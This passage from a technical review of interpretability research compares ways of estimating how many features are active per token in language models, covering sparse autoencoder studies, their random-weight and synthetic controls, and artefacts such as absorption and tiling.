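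Tests of the latents' usefulness do not determine the right K either. Gao and colleagues checked how well single latents matched 61 properties that they expected the model to represent, such as sentiment. Raising K improved the match at first and then made it worse. But with a smaller K, the latents were easier to describe by the tokens on which they were active.

Even SAEs with a small K had a few very common latents in GPT-2 small. One, active on about 40 per cent of tokens, was stronger later in the text, and another, active on about 35 per cent, was stronger near the beginning. A third, active on about 30 per cent, responded mainly to the first token and weakly to others. A fourth, active on about 20 per cent, responded most strongly to repetitive text. The average number of active latents per token is the sum of the latents' frequencies, so these four add about 1.25 to it. Gao and colleagues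 think the two position latents would have been active even more often if the TopK rule had not removed their smaller values. A model could therefore have many common but weak features that look rare in such an SAE.

Differences between layers or tokens are more informative than the count itself, because researchers can hold K and the dictionary size fixed. In GPT-2 small, the reconstruction error rose from layer to layer and then fell in the last two. If a higher error means more active features, this agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that BERT was sparsest in its earliest and latest layers. Tokens later in the text were also harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations of these tokens contain more features. This fits the idea that the number of active features grows over a text, although the passages were only 64 tokens long. In both comparisons, a higher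 error could instead mean that sums of directions describe the activations less well.

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with K = 32 on normally distributed data with 768 dimensions. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3 per cent, whereas the corresponding exponent for real GPT-2 activations implies a reduction of about 16 per cent. Real activations therefore have structure that a larger dictionary can exploit. Sparse features would provide such structure, but so would groups of similar activations.

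### Effective features over the whole text

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count in which rare and weak latents carry less weight. They add up each latent's values over a large sample of tokens and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share p. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one latent has 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2.

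F is closer to the number of features m that a layer represents than to the number active on a given token, because the shares combine all tokens. A thousand equally strong latents count as 1,000 effective features whether one is active at a time or all of them always are. Rare features, however, barely affect F.

In an early layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at least once, and they amounted to 5,600 effective features. Elsewhere the paper puts the peak for this layer at 10,000. Both 5,600 and 10,000 are more than ten times the model's width of 512. If the latents match features, this supports the claim that features outnumber dimensions, but it does not show how many are active together.

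Bereska and colleagues advise using F to compare networks rather than as a literal count. In small networks trained on several artificial tasks, F stopped growing as they enlarged the dictionary, but only if the SAE's penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the SAE kept splitting features into finer ones.

In a comparison that does concern sparsity, Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and forced their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The number of effective features never rose above the number of dimensions, and eventually the networks failed at the task. Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because these tasks need much the same features on every input, which rules out superposition. This agrees with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which superposition depended on sparse data.

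### Directions for words in the vocabulary

An SAE's dictionary is trained to be sparse. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, counted active directions with a dictionary that was not trained for sparsity. Most of their results come from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation most raises that token's score, at the current position or a later one. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts.

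The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of token directions. Gurnee and colleagues searched for good reconstructions that used only a few directions, then gradually allowed more. They stopped when adding another direction improved the reconstruction less than adding one from a random set of the same size. This comparison, rather than a setting like K, determines the count.

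In the first third of the layers, the count was near zero. It then rose to a median of about 25 and stayed there until shortly before the model's output. This is the closest result here to a measured active count in a recent large model, but it covers only one kind of feature and a small part of the activation. The directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions did. The remaining variance could come from a few strong features or from hundreds of weak ones.

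This method can also miss weak features. By the earlier formula for the largest overlap, the best-matching of 100,000 random directions in a layer of width 4,096 explains about 2 ln m / d, or 0.6 per cent, of an activation's variance. A vocabulary direction that contributed less than this would be indistinguishable from a random one.

Gurnee and colleagues also note that 25 active directions need not mean 25 separate concepts. To investigate this, they gave the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they recorded which words from the list ranked among the top 25 vocabulary tokens in at least one of the middle and later layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of the preceding words met this criterion, no matter how many there were. At any single layer, only one or two ranked in the top 25.

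Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the model had read the first few words, nearly all 80 words were present in the activation, including ones it had not read yet. The model apparently represented the category by activating the directions for many of its members together. When a list changed category, the old words disappeared within a few commas. Because the directions come and go as a group, counting them would overstate how many independent things such an activation represents.

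The study also provides a hint about z, the number of active tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about two concepts while it did something else, both could be present on the same token. But the model had difficulty with a multi-step calculation while another concept was present, so perhaps only a few such demanding tasks can run at once. These tasks are a small part of what the model does, however. Removing the ten strongest vocabulary directions across a range of layers severely reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions, but changed most predictions of ordinary text much less. Most of the tasks in text prediction must therefore rely on other directions, and these experiments do not count those tasks.

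### The shape of the activations

Some tests of sparsity don't require a dictionary. One estimates the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is the number of independent ways they vary around a given point. Suppose a three-dimensional layer represents eight features, two of which are active at a time with varying strengths. Each pair of features defines a plane, so the activations lie on 28 intersecting planes. An estimate based on close neighbours would usually give a dimension of two, although the planes together span all three dimensions. In a larger layer with k features active at a time, a similar estimate should give roughly k, while PCA on all the activations should give a much higher number.

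Activations can have a low intrinsic dimension without being sparse, because they may lie on a smooth curved surface. The circle for the days of the week, for example, is one-dimensional. The estimate can also miss active features. A feature that is always either off or at full strength adds no dimension, because its strength is the same in nearby activations that share it.

Bereska and colleagues compare their results with those of Ansuini and colleagues, who found in 2019 that intrinsic dimension in image classifiers rises over the early layers and then falls. The number of effective features in Pythia-70M also peaks early but rises again towards the end. Even a closer match would only mean that the two quantities change similarly across layers, and would not give a value for k.

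Another test is whether a model produces activations partway between two others. If two activations have k active features each, the point halfway between them has up to 2k, each at half strength. A model whose activations are always sums of few features should seldom produce such points. Gurnee and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the embedding of a country name with a mixture of the embeddings of two country names, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

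The later layers therefore treated the two countries as alternatives. We would expect this if each country had its own features and the model corrected small errors. But a network with a dense code could also settle on one of two interpretations, so the result is better evidence that the representation is discrete than that it is sparse.

### Probe readings that are not close to zero

If features are sparse, a histogram of a linear probe's readings should have a tall, narrow peak at zero and a few high values far to the right. A probe for a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 should pick up only interference on the other 9,999. With 20 features active at full strength in a layer of width 4,096, the typical false reading is about 0.07, compared with 1 when the feature is present.

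In practice, probes usually return scores well away from zero on most tokens. This is an informal observation rather than a systematic measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the sparsity assumption. There are several possible explanations, with different implications for k:

- **The probe combines several features.** A probe for deception might respond to features for lying, secrecy, fiction and many other things. If it combined 50 independent features, each active on 2 per cent of tokens, at least one would be active on 64 per cent of tokens. The individual features could still be sparse.
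- **The feature is common in the test data.** Researchers often test a probe on texts that they chose for their connection with the property. A deception feature might be active throughout such texts and still be rare in ordinary ones.
- **The probe overlaps with a feature that is always active.** This would move all the readings away from zero by a similar amount, and subtracting the average would largely correct it.
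- **Many features are active.** For interference alone to produce a typical false reading of 0.3 at this width, about 370 unrelated features would have to be active at full strength.

Only the last explanation would contradict the claim that few features are active on each token. To distinguish it from the others, researchers could run probes for very specific properties on ordinary text and measure how widely the readings spread around their average. A wide spread for many unrelated probes would suggest that many features are active on each token, while a narrow spread would suggest that the usual scores reflect broad probes or unrepresentative texts.

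### The counts compared

The table lists the main counts, including the one Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. The entries measure different quantities. The lowest entries cover only words from a list, and the highest combine all tokens. Only the figures from sparse coding, the SAEs and the vocabulary directions are estimates of how many directions are active on one token.

| Method | Model | Layer | Count | What the count assumes |
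|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (Deng and colleagues) | Small BERT and TinyStories models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo | Token embeddings | About 20 or less | Weak features count for less, and there are only a few features per dimension |
| TopK SAE (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Three-quarters and five-sixths of the way through | Set in advance, for example at 32 or 128 | Every token has the same number of active features |
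| SAE with a penalty (Templeton and colleagues) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | Fewer than 300 | The penalty and dictionary size suit the model's own features |
| Entropy of SAE latents (Bereska and colleagues) | Pythia-70M | An early layer | 5,600 or 10,000 over all tokens | Latents match features, and rare ones matter little |
| Vocabulary directions (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From about 38% to 92% of the way through | Median of about 25 | Each feature corresponds to one vocabulary token and stands out from chance |
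| Words from an unrelated list (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same range | About 6 over all these layers, 1 or 2 at a single layer | A word is present if it ranks in the top 25 |

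## Could the measured sparsity come from the method?

Some of the measured sparsity probably comes from the method. SAEs return short lists of easily described latents even for a transformer with random weights, and they can split a feature that is always active into many latents that each look rare. But the method does not explain all of the sparsity. Some latents are active on a large share of tokens even though SAE training favours short lists, and trained models have more abstract latents than random ones. These results are consistent with a language model using a small set of directions almost constantly and a much larger set rarely.

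An SAE's training settings largely determine how many of its latents are active, so the count alone is weak evidence that the model itself is sparse. Deng and colleagues included controls for their older method, and later researchers ran controls on transformers and SAEs.

### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing from text, so any sparse structure in it must come from the input, the architecture or the SAE. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension and kept 32 latents active in total for each token.

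For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model read passages in which the latent was active and described what the latent responded to. It then used the description to predict which tokens activated the latent.

| Version of the transformer | Do the descriptions predict activity? | Variety of tokens that activate a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Increases in later layers |
| Random weights, scaled like the trained ones | About as well, in the larger models | Low, with no increase in later layers |
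| Weights from before training | About as well, in the larger models | Low, with no increase in later layers |
| Trained, but with a new random vector each time a token occurs | Hardly better than chance | High |

The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained transformers about equally well. In the smallest models, the descriptions were worse for the random copies, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for one-layer models.

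A likely reason for the similar scores is that a random transformer still represents each token consistently. The SAE for the largest model had 262,144 latents, about five times the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so each token could have its own latent. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, even if the transformer has learned nothing about days.

Random layers can also pass on sparsity from their input. If an activation is a sum of 20 feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of 20 new directions with the same strengths. Heap and colleagues found that random layers with a ReLU may add apparent sparsity. After they passed normally distributed vectors through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sparse. They do not know which effect matters more in transformers.

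The control therefore shows that describable latents can arise without learning, but not that the sparsity is false. Each position in a text contains one of about 50,000 tokens, which is sparse information that an SAE may recover correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that SAEs fail on trained models. SAEs also do not find convincing structure in everything, since they reconstructed activations much less well in the version with a new random vector at every occurrence of a token.

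The variety of tokens that each latent responds to is better evidence that training adds something. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect if they represented more abstract features. Heap and colleagues regard this measure as preliminary. The high variety in the noise control is a reason for caution, because a latent with no clear meaning also responds to many tokens.

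### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the transformer. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, training could change the directions, but random weights determined which activations each latent responded to.

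With an average of 160 latents active, a normal SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance. The version with restricted movement explained 79 per cent, the one with random directions 58 per cent and the one with random responses 60 per cent. The versions were closer on other tests. With 225 latents active, the best single latent identified a concept such as a text's language or sentiment with an average accuracy of 0.70, whether the directions were learned or random.

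The version with restricted movement is only partly random. A direction with an overlap of 0.8 with its starting value can still have an overlap of about 0.6 with a feature, whereas two random directions at this width typically overlap by 0.02. This makes it unsurprising that this version did almost as well as a normal SAE. The version with fixed random directions is a stricter control, and it explained much less of the variance.

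Much of the 58 per cent that random directions explain can come from having so many to choose from. For an activation with no structure, the 160 best-matching directions in a random dictionary of this size would each have an overlap of about 0.07 with it. Adding them with equal weights could explain about 40 per cent of the activation. A reconstruction that explains a large part of the variance with 160 latents is therefore weak evidence that the activation consists of 160 features.

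Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active at once. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but three other types of SAE recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When the features' frequencies ranged from one in 16 to about one in 300,000, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

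These data may have been harder for an SAE than a language model's activations are. The earlier formula for linear readout allows only one or two features to be active at a time in a layer with 100 dimensions and 3,200 features. The results are also better evidence about the number of features than about how many are active at once. In the data with uneven frequencies, the most common 43 per cent of features account for nearly 99 per cent of all activity, so an SAE could miss more than half of the features and still have almost the right number active on each token.

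Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The TopK result supports this, since it shows that at least one widely used design can find sparse features when they exist and occur about equally often. But good reconstructions and clear descriptions cannot establish that a TopK SAE has found such features in a language model.

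### Latents that are active much of the time

If the method made everything look sparse, latents that are often active should be uncommon or unstable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, which it calls dense. Most of its results come from SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most of the latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a partner like this. Latent activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the two latents in a pair are each active on 45 per cent of tokens, but never on the same token, the SAE shows two fairly common features where the model may have a single quantity that matters on 90 per cent of tokens.

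Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training creates dense latents by itself. They removed the space spanned by the dense latents from the model's last-layer activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Both results held for two dictionary sizes. The number of dense latents also settled early in training and did not fall as training continued.

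This is good evidence that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activation. It does not show that this part contains dense features, because a dense latent could also combine many sparse features with similar directions, and removing the space would remove those too. For some dense latents, though, Sun and colleagues found a likely function:

| What the latents represent | Evidence | Where in the model |
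|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or text | The reading along the direction correlates with the distance from the last full stop, line break or start of the text | Sentence and paragraph mainly in early layers, text throughout |
| The current topic | Changing the direction's value moves the model's writing towards or away from the topic | Middle layers |
| How certain the next-token prediction is | Removing some of these directions changes the spread of the predicted probabilities | Last layers |
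| The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens the direction most favours or suppresses share a first letter | Last layer |
| Words with content, such as nouns and verbs | The word's part of speech predicts fairly well whether the latent is active | Early layers |
| The direction of greatest variance | The latent's direction closely matches the first one from PCA | Many layers |

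It makes sense for some of these to be dense. For example, a model always needs to track its approximate position in a sentence to predict a full stop.

The topic latents raise a different problem, because their meaning seems to change from text to text. In one article, one latent in a pair was active on facts about a casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues had the model continue texts while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other, and a second language model judged which latent each continuation matched. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was unsure in only 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. If these latents mark whichever topic is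 current, a single dense direction can represent what would otherwise require many rare features. However, Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that the latents represent some general property that is hard to describe.

Most latents are not dense, even if all the dense ones are real. In the model's last layer, 21 latents for first letters made up about 20 per cent of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or less than 1 per cent of the dictionary. Each dense latent is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they would still add at least ten to the average number of active latents. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

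### What SAEs leave out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct could be rare features missing from its dictionary, or something dense. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It calls all of the error "dark matter", whereas Anthropic's notes use the term for features too rare to find.

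A linear function of the original activation predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length, and between 15 and 72 per cent of the error itself, depending on the SAE and the layer. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Missing features would explain why the error's length is so predictable. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, each of which is either off or has a fixed strength s. Its squared length is then the sum of s² over the active features. A probe built by adding all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, also returns s² for each active feature, so it predicts the squared length exactly. The prediction becomes less accurate if strengths vary or directions overlap.

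Engels and colleagues found that a probe could predict the squared length of the whole activation almost perfectly. They see this as support for the view that activations are sums of linear features. It is weaker evidence that those features are sparse, because the argument also holds for perpendicular features that are active half the time.

The table compares the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict with the part that it cannot.

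| Test | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a larger dictionary, with about 60 latents active | Shrinks | Stays about constant in the middle layers |
| Predictability of its squared length | Higher | Lower |
| Variance left unexplained by a new SAE trained on this part | 54% | 59% |
| Descriptions of the new SAE's latents | About 5 percentage points more accurate | Less accurate |
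| Effect on the language model's predictions | Roughly proportional to its size | Roughly proportional to its size |

The linear part therefore probably contains rare features that larger dictionaries could find. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes, such as slightly wrong directions or strengths. If so, it isn't evidence of dense structure in the language model.

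They tested this interpretation by treating an SAE's reconstructions as if they were the original activations. They added noise to these activations to imitate a dense component, and to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates of the two components had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. However, the procedure did not work on sums of random directions, so its success depends on how the directions are arranged.

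There may also be a dense component. As the dictionary grows, the total error appears to level off above the nonlinear part. In Engels and colleagues' proposed model, the difference is dense structure that no dictionary of sparse features would capture. This is an extrapolation to dictionaries larger than any they tested, and assumes the nonlinear part stays constant.

The SAE's one-step calculation of its latents explains little of the nonlinear part of the error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but chose the active latents with a slower search, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and hardly changed the nonlinear part. Allowing more latents to be active did reduce the nonlinear part, so some of the error may come from allowing too few.

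### Setting the active count too low

An SAE with too few active latents also learns the wrong directions. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1, and an SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. If the latents match the features, the squared error is 1 whenever both features are active. If inputs with both features are as common as inputs with only the first, tilting the first latent's direction 32 degrees towards the second feature reduces the total error by 62 per cent, but the latent then responds to a mixture of the two features.

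*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens more generally. In one of its toy models, 50 perpendicular features had correlated activity, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct. If two features tended to occur together, the latent for one included some of the other's direction. If they tended not to occur together, it included some of the opposite direction.

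Researchers who compare SAEs by their error at a fixed active count could reject a correct one. At an active count of 5, the trained SAE had incorrect directions but a mean squared error of only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the count is too low, a small change from the correct directions always reduces the expected error.

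Mixed latents overlap more because several of them contain parts of the same features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculated the average size of the overlap between latents' directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the correct count of 11 active latents. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, it began to rise sharply when the count fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also worked best as probes on more than 100 tasks at roughly this count. Many public SAEs have counts below 100.

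By the formula for linear readout, a layer of Gemma's width (2,304) with 32,768 unrelated features can have only about 28 active at full strength. So although a count of 200 is only about 9 per cent of the width, many of those features would probably have to be weak or correlated.

The figure is an indirect estimate of k, however. In one Gemma layer, overlap was low over a wide range of counts, and in another type of SAE it was lowest between 250 and 300. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better for identifying clearly wrong counts than for finding the exact optimum. The best count may also depend on dictionary size. A count of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

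### General features hidden in specific ones

Even if an SAE has enough active latents, it can make general features look rarer than they are. Suppose a model has features for "animal" and "dog", with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. Every dog is an animal, so an accurate SAE would activate two latents for a dog. But an SAE can also reconstruct the activation perfectly with only the "dog" latent, if that latent's direction is the sum of both features' directions. The "animal" latent then responds only to other animals, and the sum of the latents' values for a dog falls from 2 to about 1.4.

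Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. It lowers the number of active latents and makes the general feature look less common than it is. If a model used four nested features, such as "animal", "mammal", "dog" and "poodle", the SAE could represent all of them with one active latent. Compositional codes consist largely of general, frequently used features, so an SAE may hide the features that would count against sparsity.

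Mixing and absorption can make the number of active latents in an SAE lower than the number of active features. Splitting can make it higher if several latents that respond to variants of one feature are active together. We therefore cannot correct the latent count just by raising it.

### A constant feature that looks rare

An SAE can also represent a feature that is always active with many latents that are each rarely active. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points on a circle, data that contains one two-dimensional feature that is always active. They found that an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a smaller part of it.

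Simple geometry explains the slight improvement. With evenly spaced latents, two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly. The sum of their values falls towards 1 as the latents get closer together:

| Latents on the circle | Share of points on which each is active | Average sum of the latents' values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.05 |
| 32 | 6% | 1.003 |

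The table assumes ideal values for the latents, which a real SAE only approximates. Two latents are active at a time in each case, so latents in the larger dictionary are active less often, although the feature has not changed.

This problem, known as tiling, could also affect how many features a growing dictionary finds. Suppose that features with several dimensions have frequencies proportional to r^−(1+α), where r is their rank, and that covering a feature with n latents leaves an error proportional to n^−β. Training should add latents wherever they reduce the total error most. If β is larger than α, adding more latents to the same feature soon stops being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller than α, new latents keep going to common features, and the number of features found grows only as the number of latents to the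 power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a million latents would cover only about 10,000 features.

These exponents are illustrative, and applying them to a language model would require measuring how well its features can be tiled. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath still assume sparsity. Their model of activations allows features to have several dimensions, but each is active on only a small share of inputs. The circles for days and months fit this description. Still, tiling makes it risky to treat every rare latent as a separate rare feature.

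### A small dense part and a large sparse part

Several of these results fit a mixed picture better than either a purely sparse or a purely dense one. In the mixed picture, an activation is the sum of a small number of rare features and a dense part:

activation = sum of the active sparse features + dense part

Engels and colleagues use this equation to analyse SAE errors. The dense part of the equation can include noise, nonlinear features or anything else that does not fit into a few directions. But the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied occupy relatively few directions. A model could have both kinds of dense structure, but only the second is easy for an SAE to find.

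Unlike a purely sparse model, a mix of sparse and dense features explains why dense latents reappear unless researchers remove a particular space, and why some of them track position and how certain the model's predictions are. The mix also fits Lubana and colleagues' finding that activations contain a large, slowly changing component and a part that is new at each token.

A purely dense code does not readily explain why some latents represent specific people and places, or why latents in trained models activate on a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Gao and colleagues found a benefit from larger dictionaries, but this is weaker evidence against a dense code because groups of similar activations could also produce that benefit.

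The size of the dense part is much less certain. Counting dense latents may underestimate it, because tiling and absorption can make common features look rare. The count may also be too high if many of those latents are mixtures of sparse features.

A small dense part also doesn't fully explain an active count of 200. The roughly 105 dense latents in Gemma's last layer would represent about 50 quantities if they formed opposite pairs. Even if all 50 were active on every token and caused no interference, about 150 other active features would remain, more than five times the limit of 28. Most of those would still have to be weak or correlated.

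Adding a dense component with a limited number of dimensions to an SAE could test the mixed picture. Engels and colleagues suggest such a design and note that Tasissa and colleagues have developed a method for data with both sparse and dense parts. If a small dense part is separate from the sparse features, the first few dozen dense dimensions should greatly reduce both the error and the number of sparse latents needed, and further dimensions should help much less. If every added dimension instead brings a steady improvement, that would suggest that features range continuously from rare to common, with no clear division between sparse and dense.
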